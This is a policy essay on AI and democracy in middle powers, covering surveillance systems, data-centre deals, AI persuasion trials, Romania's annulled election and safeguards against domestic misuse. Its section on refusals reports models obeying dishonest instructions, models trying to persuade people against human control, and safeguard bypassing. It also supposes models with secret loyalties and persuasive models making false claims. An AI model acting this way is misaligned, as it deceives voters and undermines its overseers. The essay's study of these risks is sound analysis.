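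Police banned the Budapest Pride march in June 2025. The mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event, and well over 100,000 people came by the organisers' count. Police then said they would not pursue the marchers, because the mayor's assurances might have misled people who took part. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026.

The political risk of fining so many voters before an election seems a better explanation for the lack of fines than the size of the crowd. If software identified 100,000 marchers and an official spent 15 minutes on each fine, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 people for a year, which any national police force could manage. AI would not reduce the political risk, but it might help a government that chose its targets carefully. Police could fine only teachers, for instance, whose employers would hear about it.

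The law may also have deterred some people from marching, but a count of marchers can't show how many. Orbán still lost the election in April 2026.

### Six AI systems in democracies and autocracies

Hungary passed its law after V-Dem had stopped classing its government as democratic. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) ask whether AI systems that help officials act in authoritarian ways differ between democracies and autocracies. They expected large differences.

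The study covers six systems that use machine learning or a similar method for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. The systems were chosen because they come from countries with different kinds of regime and because English-language sources describe each one in enough detail. The study traces each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use.

| System | User | Type of regime | Purpose | What became of it |
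|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | Police, businesses and residents in the United States | Liberal democracy | Tracking number plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | British police | Electoral democracy | Finding suspects | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | City of Amsterdam | Liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud | Scrapped |
| Lavender | Israeli military in Gaza | Electoral democracy | Recommending military targets | Reportedly no longer used |
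| IJOP | Police in Xinjiang, China | Closed autocracy | Flagging security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Electoral autocracy | Payment by face | Expanding |

The comparison follows six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

- **Coercive capacity** is how far the executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion. Flock cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities and connect to national police databases, some of them reportedly out of date.
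- **Accountability erosion** means that oversight weakens or disappears. British officers have wide discretion over when using a facial recognition van is proportionate.
- **Symbolic safeguards** exist mainly on paper. Israel's military says that analysts verify Lavender's targets, but investigative reports describe checks of about 20 seconds to see whether the target was male.
- **Information control** includes invasive monitoring. IJOP brings together medical, biometric, location and communications data on Uyghurs.
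- **Anticipatory repression** punishes people before they act. Moscow police arrested past protesters ahead of big holidays.
- **Boundary control** sorts people into groups with fewer rights. In tests, SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens.

Sania and colleagues find the same features behind these practices in democracies and autocracies: systems merged data collected for other purposes, operated in legal gaps and relied on users who ignored the rules. The systems did not need central control. Flock's network is split among so many owners that it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse. The systems did not have to be advanced either. IJOP collects data with sophisticated cameras, but its rules for deciding whom to detain are reportedly simple.

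This is good evidence that a democracy can build such a system, but it doesn't show how often democracies do, because all six systems were already controversial and well documented. Sania and colleagues also leave for later work the features that a democracy would rely on to restrain abuse. Those features may matter, since Amsterdam's officials tested SlimmeCheck for bias, published the results and shut it down, and it is the only one of the six that a government formally dismantled. But the American and British systems kept growing, so democratic institutions did not reliably stop them.

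This finding is compatible with Carter and Carter's, that importing Huawei's technology increased digital repression only in autocracies. Carter and Carter measured repression, while Sania and colleagues looked for features that make it easier. A democracy could have all these features but see little repression until someone in office decided to use them.

### Data-centre deals in the Netherlands and Britain

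Governments also make AI policy by deciding where data centres go and who pays for them. Offering a foreign investor cheap land or a quick permit is ordinary industrial policy, and voters may well want it. Such a deal becomes a problem for democracy if officials hide its terms from the people meant to approve them, or if later governments and courts can't change them.

#### Zeewolde

Meta wanted to build a data centre on 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, a Dutch municipality of about 23,000 people. A company called Polder Networks submitted the application, and the municipality at first kept Meta's name confidential. The site would have used about 1,380 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, a little over 1 percent of Dutch consumption. Zeewolde stood to gain about 400 permanent jobs and some local revenue, while the rest of the country would have had to supply the electricity. Like other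 heavy users, the data centre would have paid a lower rate of energy tax per unit than households.

Zeewolde's council approved the zoning plan for Meta's data centre in December 2021 by 11 votes to 8. The Dutch Senate then asked the government to prevent irreversible steps, which mattered because the state owned part of the land. In February 2022 the national government froze new permits for the largest data centres in most of the country, but Zeewolde's was too far along to be covered. A local party opposed to the project came first in the municipal election that March. Meta paused its plans within days and dropped them in July.

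Voters, a legislature and a national ministry all affected a deal that had begun in secret with Meta, one of the world's largest companies. Meta could also leave easily because it could build elsewhere. A company that had already spent billions on the site would have had more reason to fight.

#### Iver

Britain has made it easier to get data centres approved. It classed them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and since early 2026 developers of large ones in England have been able to ask for ministers, instead of the local council, to decide on their applications. The government also plans electricity discounts in designated AI Growth Zones, of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load all year would save about £21 million. The owner would gain most directly, and the discount does not by itself give British hospitals,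 courts or universities any right to use the chips.

In July 2025 the British government allowed a 90-megawatt data centre on protected land at Iver, west of London, on appeal after Buckinghamshire's planners had refused it. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the permission in court, and in January 2026 the government conceded that it should not stand. Ministers had decided that the project needed no full environmental assessment because planned measures would limit its impact, but they had not required the developer to carry out those measures.

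Moving such decisions from councils to ministers centralises power at the expense of local voters, but it is not democratic backsliding, because the ministers answer to Parliament and, at Iver, still had to obey planning law. The campaigners' victory was narrow. When a court quashes a planning permission, the decision goes back to the government, which can approve the same building again if it attaches binding conditions.

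## Experiments on AI persuasion and voters' defence of democracy

Voters used elections against a data-centre deal in Zeewolde and an entrenched government in Hungary. AI would weaken that protection if a campaign or a foreign state could use it to change enough votes. Large experiments now show that conversations with AI can change political opinions, at least among people who agree to talk to it.

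### Trials before three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters before real elections. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model that argued for one of two leading candidates, and asked about their preferences before and after the chat. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

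The American trial, held about two months before the 2024 presidential election, had 2,306 participants. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. The model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, although Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives the figure as 2.3.

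The effects were much larger in the two middle powers. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they would vote if the election were held that day (Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)).

Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had known Trump for years, whereas Mark Carney had become leader of Canada's Liberals only weeks before the trial there. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a smaller test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. If familiarity makes voters harder to persuade, AI could matter more in elections with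 new parties or little-known candidates.

The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence. When the researchers prevented this, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later.

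### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested which features of an AI model change minds. 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than one point, so fears about AI that knows each voter's weaknesses look overstated for now.

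The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A campaign could perhaps correct the errors without losing many converts, but it would have little reason to do so if voters didn't notice them.

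The trial gives reason to doubt that the main AI suppliers can prevent political misuse. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points on average. A party or a foreign intelligence service could therefore get most of the persuasive effect from a model that no supplier could withdraw.

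Studies differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In the British trial, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word text. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive to Americans than a generic message. The British trial also found that tailoring added little.

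### AI against expert persuaders

AI has been more persuasive than skilled campaigners in text conversations, so price isn't its only advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

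AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage probably wouldn't carry over to a doorstep conversation or a televised debate, where nobody can deliver 37 claims in a few minutes.

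People were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims they heard that were false.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their opinions, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an election in autumn, and nobody knows whether repeating it would add to the effect.

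Opinions are also an imperfect guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with AI made British adults more likely to sign a real petition, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. AI may therefore be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and none of these trials checked whether people voted.

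### From a conversation to an election result

Researchers paid participants in these trials to hold a conversation, but a campaign would first have to attract people, which is much harder. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, fewer than 1 percent wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes.

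Chen and colleagues put the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for ordinary video adverts. The comparison favours the chatbot because they assume that conversations keep their full effect outside a survey, while video adverts keep just 1 percent of theirs. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how convincing a message is and too little on how many people see it.

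#### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical country has 10 million adults, 7 million of whom vote. In one case, a campaign shows an advert to 5 million adults, and 1 percent of them talk to the campaign's chatbot. In the other, a supplier biases an everyday AI assistant that 3 million adults already consult about politics.

In both cases the conversation has a 10-point effect, taken here to mean that 10 in every 100 people switch to the favoured candidate. A third of those who switch still support that candidate on election day, and half of that third vote. Rival campaigns win back half of those voters.

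| Invented example | Campaign chatbot | Tilted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who talk to the AI | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Switch after the conversation | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Still persuaded on election day | about 1,700 | 100,000 |
| Vote | about 830 | 50,000 |
| Remain after rival campaigns | about 420 | 25,000 |
| Change in the candidate's vote share | 0.006 points | 0.36 points |

Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, but the campaign chatbot would still matter only in an almost tied election. The tilted assistant could change the gap by 0.7 points, enough to decide some elections but well below Levin's average estimate for a great power's help.

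The two results differ entirely because of how many people the AI reaches. A foreign supplier with millions of regular users therefore has an advantage over a foreign agency buying adverts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

The example probably overstates what a tilted assistant could do. The 10-point effects came from models that argued openly and at length with opponents of a candidate, and an assistant that did this to everyone would soon cause a scandal. The experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also suggests that people resist a chatbot they think is partisan. A supplier would have to be subtler, which would probably make each conversation less persuasive.

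### Romania's annulled election

Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second and third place in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, so even a small effect on voters could have decided who reached the run-off. The surprise winner of the round was Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had praised Vladimir Putin and declared no campaign spending. He took 23 percent after campaigning largely on TikTok.

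The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the campaign. On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

#### What investigators established

The court found that Georgescu's campaign had broken funding rules, and that hidden use of digital technology and AI had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It did not estimate how many votes this had changed or blame any particular foreign state.

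The intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and a Romanian businessman who had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users. They also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, though the recount had not changed the result. They compared the online campaign to Russian operations in other countries but did not prove that Russia had run it. They described mostly paid influencers and coordinated accounts, so Romania is not an example of the persuasive conversations in the trials.

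Later findings about the online campaign for Georgescu differed. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said others had hijacked its campaign. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, which he denies. The prosecutor general also linked the online campaign to companies in Russia. But TikTok had told the European Commission that it found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that a Republican-led committee of the US Congress published in 2026.

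The evidence of secret funding and coordinated promotion is therefore fairly strong, and Russian involvement is plausible, but nobody has shown that either changed the result. Many Romanians had their own reasons to vote against the established parties, including anger about prices and corruption.

#### The cost of annulment

The court cancelled more than 9 million votes based on documents it had not seen when it approved the result four days earlier. The election authority then barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and the court upheld the ban. In the first round in May 2025, another far-right candidate, George Simion, won 41 percent, more than he and Georgescu had won together in November. The centrist mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, beat him in the run-off with 54 percent.

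Voters eventually got a competitive election, and the losing side's appeal failed. But if Russia wanted Romanians to distrust their elections, the annulment may have served that aim better than the TikTok campaign did. The annulment also gave the United States a grievance, which Vice-President JD Vance raised in a speech in Munich in February 2025.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, advised in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and not on classified intelligence alone. It added that online campaigning is particularly hard to assess, because a court has to show both that someone broke the law and that this could have affected the result. The persuasion trials can't provide that proof, because they measure the average effect on participants, not what changed a particular country's vote.

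### Whether voters punish undemocratic candidates

Courts would have less reason to intervene if voters themselves rejected candidates who break democratic rules. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether Americans do so. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings.

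In Graham and Svolik's experiment, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percent of their votes. But Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would punish such a candidate if it meant voting for the other party, as it usually does in the United States. People with strong party loyalties or extreme policy views were the least willing.

Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues ran similar experiments in seven European countries, including Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden, for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023). Tolerance for undemocratic candidates was highest among supporters of the illiberal right and people with little interest in politics. The second group matters here because people who knew less about politics were also easier for AI to persuade in the American trial.

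Europe's party systems may make it easier for voters to punish parties that undermine democracy. A Dutch conservative who objects to one party's attacks on judges can vote for another conservative party, while an American conservative usually has to vote for a Democrat or stay at home. Hungary's 2026 election fits this idea. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member, led a centre-right party, so disillusioned Fidesz voters could remove Orbán without voting for the left.

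Voters may also fail to recognise a violation of democratic rules. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan reports experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies. People tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served policies they wanted, and acceptable behaviour as undemocratic when it served policies they disliked. In Poland, Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen found that voters less committed to liberal ideas of democracy were less likely to punish candidates who broke democratic rules.

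In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that Americans objected much more to foreign interference when it favoured the other party. A leader who received foreign help might therefore lose few loyal supporters if it became public.

These experiments probably make voters look more vigilant than they are, because each one gives participants a plain description of what the candidate did. A real government would call the same measure judicial reform and offer reasons for it. AI models are good at producing many reasons, so they might help people excuse a violation or help the opposition explain why it matters. The trials described here changed opinions about policies and candidates, but they did not test whether AI can persuade voters to accept a broken rule, which would be more relevant to democratic backsliding.

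### Whether AI models refuse

Officials and soldiers, as well as voters, can stop a leader from breaking the rules. Colonel Kim delayed Yoon's helicopters by refusing an order, and an AI model doing an official's work could in principle refuse one too. Published tests of whether AI models refuse requests have concentrated on weapons, hacking and ordinary crime. Evidence about how they respond to requests to silence opponents or evade a constitution is mostly indirect.

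In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues instructed people and AI models to cheat for money, for instance by misreporting the roll of a die. The models obeyed openly dishonest instructions far more often than people did. This is a reason not to assume that a model would be as reluctant to obey as the person it replaced. But cheating in a small game is much less serious than arresting members of parliament, and developers train models to be more careful about serious harm.

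Matthew Kowal and colleagues tested political harm more directly in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) by measuring whether models would try to persuade someone of harmful ideas, including ones that undermine human control. Many models often tried, and bypassing their safeguards made them more likely to try.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. The request came from a user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user later asked for help editing reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the refusal may have inconvenienced the user but does not seem to have prevented the campaign.

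A domestic leader could also avoid refusals by requesting only the part of a task that looks legitimate. Most models would probably refuse to list opposition donors for harassment, but a tax office has good reasons to ask which large donors should face an audit. Officials could then audit only the opposition's donors, and the model would have no way to detect this. Even a model that refused every improper request in testing might have a secret loyalty, meaning that it would obey such requests from a particular person or group.

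## Proposals for keeping AI access and democratic control

AI models may carry out orders that an official would refuse, so middle powers need contracts, laws and institutions that protect democracy without relying on the models' judgement. These safeguards should both make it harder for a foreign state or company to exploit a country's dependence on its AI and keep the country's own leaders answerable to voters, parliament and the courts.

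The tests can conflict. If a government ran a national AI system from the prime minister's office, foreign companies could not switch it off, but they also could not stop the prime minister from using it to track opposition politicians.

### Ways to reduce foreign leverage

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with the United States or China, share capabilities with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Chatham House concludes that none guarantees full sovereignty. Governments would pursue these strategies through access contracts, chokepoints, pooled projects and open-weight models, which differ widely in cost and in how they could fail.

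#### Access contracts

In his Forethought post, Tom Davidson suggests that middle powers help AI companies build secure data centres on their territory in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. He says these countries should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. The AI companies would gain customers and a stronger position in disputes with their own government. Once these companies sell shares to the public, middle-power governments could also invest in them in exchange for guarantees.

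This costs the public little if companies pay for the buildings and chips, and a large data centre can be running within a few years. But a company can't guarantee access that its government may forbid, as the American order of June 2026 showed. A contract therefore protects a country better against a company that wants to favour other customers than against an American government that wants to block access.

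An agreement between governments would address that problem more directly. According to Stargardter, the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June could cover either countries or companies. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron asked the United States to share its best models but also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* likewise argues that Britain should make its access valuable to Washington and the AI companies, and prepare to manage without it.

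If such a scheme approves individual organisations rather than whole countries, it could weaken democracy by favouring ministries over parliament. A parliament could consent to an access agreement only if its own staff and the courts get the same access as ministries. This condition would cost very little.

Davidson adds that companies will lose more by cutting off countries that use their AI heavily. But heavy use also increases the country's own losses from a cut-off, often by more than the company's, so it is a poor defence unless the country has a fallback.

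#### Chokepoints

Davidson wants middle powers that supply chips or chip-making equipment to be willing to sell to China instead if the United States denies them frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) disagrees. It notes that the American industry needs European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers, but warns that using this dependence to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

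American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so selling it to China could break American law. Brookings expects the United States to react even to a friendly joint effort, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip sales or using security ties to discourage members. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it.

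Turning to China would also replace dependence on a weakening democracy with dependence on an autocracy that has no interest in its customers' elections. A chokepoint can discourage the United States from cutting off a country even if nobody threatens to use it, so Brookings's restraint gives up less leverage than it seems to. The strategy is easier for a country that already has a chokepoint, since another country might need decades to build one.

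#### Pooled development and procurement

ECFR proposes that the European Union let other middle powers use its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large public-private data centres, in return for money and access to those countries' computing facilities. The participants would also research alternatives to current methods, hoping for a breakthrough that would make frontier AI cheaper. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) supports a similar plan to pool compute, data and talent, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes.

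Brookings proposes a narrower focus on robotics and on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar services, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It estimates that even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. By comparison, the EU's gigafactory tender of July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

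Governments could find much of the money by changing what they already buy. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing 1 percent of that to jointly developed AI would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the tender. Brookings wants these commitments to be binding and open to Japanese and South Korean suppliers as well as European ones. The Bennett School (2025) proposes a national version, in which British companies would receive a rising share of public spending on AI.

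If pooling fails, the most likely reason is that members disagree about who pays and who is in charge. Brookings contrasts Airbus, a company with its own budget and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American providers. American control over chips would also remain a problem, since Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings recommends as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

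A single leader would find it hard to capture a system that several countries own, especially if large decisions need a supermajority, as Brookings suggests. But long purchasing commitments would bind later parliaments. If voters elected a party opposed to the project, leaving it might mean losing the AI their hospitals used. And because Brookings would base access on what members contribute rather than how they govern themselves, an autocracy could join and use the shared system against its opponents.

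#### Open-weight models

A government can download an open-weight model at almost no cost and could probably run it for routine work within months. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback and jointly buying a reserve of chips. Near-frontier Chinese models are available as open weights, though security agencies may not trust them with sensitive work. The fallback would lose value as the model aged, and would lose it quickly if developers stopped publishing their best models.

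Open-weight models show the conflict between the two tests most clearly, because a supplier can't withdraw them or stop a leader from retraining them. A country that adopts them needs stronger rules at home to replace the supplier's power to refuse.

| Option | Public cost | Time needed | Likely point of failure | Accountability at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access contract | Low if companies pay for construction | One to three years | The supplier's government forbids access | Depends on who gets access |
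| Chokepoint | Low if it already exists, apart from retaliation | None, or decades to build one | The larger country retaliates or finds a replacement | Ministers may bargain in private |
| Pooling | Much of several hundred billion dollars | First EU gigafactories around mid-2028 | Members disagree about money and control | Hard for one leader to capture, but binds later parliaments |
| Open-weight model | Low for the model, higher for chips | Months | The model becomes outdated | No supplier can refuse improper uses |

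The pooling figures come from Brookings, and the other costs and times are rough estimates.

### Davidson's two-stage plan

Davidson's plan is for a world where American companies build superintelligence and the United States comes to dominate the global economy. It has two stages, and he thinks success at either would be enough.

In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. They would secure access to AI and build factories, robots, batteries and chips. Those with nuclear weapons would keep the ability to strike back after an attack. Davidson does not recommend that middle powers develop frontier models, because he doubts they could catch up.

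The United States might break its promises once superintelligence made its allies' chips unnecessary. Davidson therefore suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if they lost access to the AI. He expects this to become realistic only late, once governments understand how much is at stake. Even then the threat would be hard to believe, because an ally that carried it out would risk war with a much stronger country.

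In the second stage, middle powers would use their remaining leverage to get the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In return, its allies would cooperate with it economically and have no reason to threaten its data centres. The United States could still become as rich as it liked.

Davidson raises a serious objection to his own idea. The promise would be binding only if the United States could never get round the AI by retraining it, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the computers that ran it. He calls this "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Other countries would also struggle to check the promise, because they would have to judge whether the AI protecting them could withstand all the people and other AI systems in the United States acting together. Davidson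 compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

He expects people in practice to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. The longer middle powers waited, the less influence they would have over the process. He wants them to start now by asking to see the rules that govern powerful AI systems in the US government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law.

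The objection is especially strong on democratic grounds, because American voters would permanently lose control of part of their foreign policy. The plan would also protect states rather than democracies, since an AI that never interfered with another country's sovereignty would do nothing about a president there who jailed the opposition. Davidson's early steps are still worth taking, because openness about how a government instructs its AI is useful even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

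### Safeguards against leaders at home

Some safeguards against domestic misuse already exist in law, although legislators wrote many of them for people or for older software.

#### Several suppliers

Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, which would make it harder for one company or official to control every system. EU procurement law mildly encourages using several suppliers. Public authorities must explain why they have not split a large contract into parts, and may limit how many parts one bidder can win. The EU's Data Act also gives customers the right to switch cloud providers. Neither law requires the police, the army and the courts to use different models.

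This safeguard conflicts with supporting a national champion. A country with only one domestic AI developer could give that company all the government's work to depend less on foreign suppliers, but the company's managers, or a minister who could pressure them, might then influence every ministry. A reasonable compromise would be to use the domestic model for some services and foreign or open-weight models for others.

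#### Access to logs

An AI system's logs can show who gave it an order and what it did. The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that police use, to record events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties for such systems until December 2027. The duties do not cover systems used only for defence or national security, where secret misuse may be hardest to find.

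Norway's EOS Committee is a useful model for oversight. Parliament appoints the committee, which can inspect the intelligence services' records and premises. Legislators could explicitly extend such a right to AI logs. Giving parliaments and courts their own copies of the logs that ministers could not delete is still only a proposal.

Courts can also rule against a system they can't examine. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government had not disclosed enough for anyone to check how it worked.

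Complete logs would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because they could reveal a government's plans and doubts. If an American company stored them, American authorities might be able to demand them. Keeping the logs on local servers under an independent body would reduce foreign leverage and make it harder for ministers to hide misuse.

#### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially when the agents work for governments. German law already places a similar duty on soldiers, forbidding them to obey an order to commit a crime.

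Training AI models to refuse illegal orders would work best when the orders are plainly illegal, such as sending armed robots to stop parliament from voting. A careful leader would first change the law or issue an emergency decree, as Yoon Suk Yeol did in South Korea. Developers could tell a model to follow the courts' reading of the law instead of the president's, but that would help little where the governing party had already filled the courts with its allies, as in Hungary. A foreign model might also put its home country's law first. During Jair Bolsonaro's trial, for example, an American model that strictly followed American sanctions could have refused to work for the Brazilian judge in charge.

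#### Limits on police and military command

Since February 2025 the AI Act has allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The rules are less strict when police identify people later from recordings. Only weeks after these limits took effect, Hungary's parliament still passed its law on using facial recognition at banned assemblies.

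The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have focused on armed conflict, so a treaty might not cover a leader who used such weapons at home. Forethought suggests requiring several officials to approve large operations, but this has not been adopted for AI. The officials would need to answer to different institutions, because a president could replace several officials in the same ministry in one day.

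#### Independent audit

Audit is the most established of these safeguards. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that six did not meet basic requirements. One of the six was a police system for predicting where crime would occur. The auditors could publish these findings because they were independent of the ministries they examined.

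National auditors can normally inspect their own government's records but not a foreign company's training data. The Bennett School argues that without control of the data and infrastructure behind AI, Britain may lack the power to audit algorithms. National control can therefore improve accountability as well as reduce dependence, but only if auditors, and not just the ministers who own the system, can inspect it.

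### What governments have agreed

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for stronger control of frontier AI. They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They urged UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

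France was not among the first signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The list, dated 21 September, has leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also report that France did not sign. Other governments could still join after 21 September.

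France did sign a later declaration, the Paris Call, which Macron announced on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as building partly on the September appeal. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed it, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), while Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed and promised ways to shut models down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

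Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the September appeal is not binding and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. The appeal could give middle powers better information about frontier models, but it does not guarantee them access. It also does little about leaders who misuse AI at home. The signatories want AI to stay under human control, but control by an autocrat would meet that condition. The signatories include ministers from two countries that are not democracies, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

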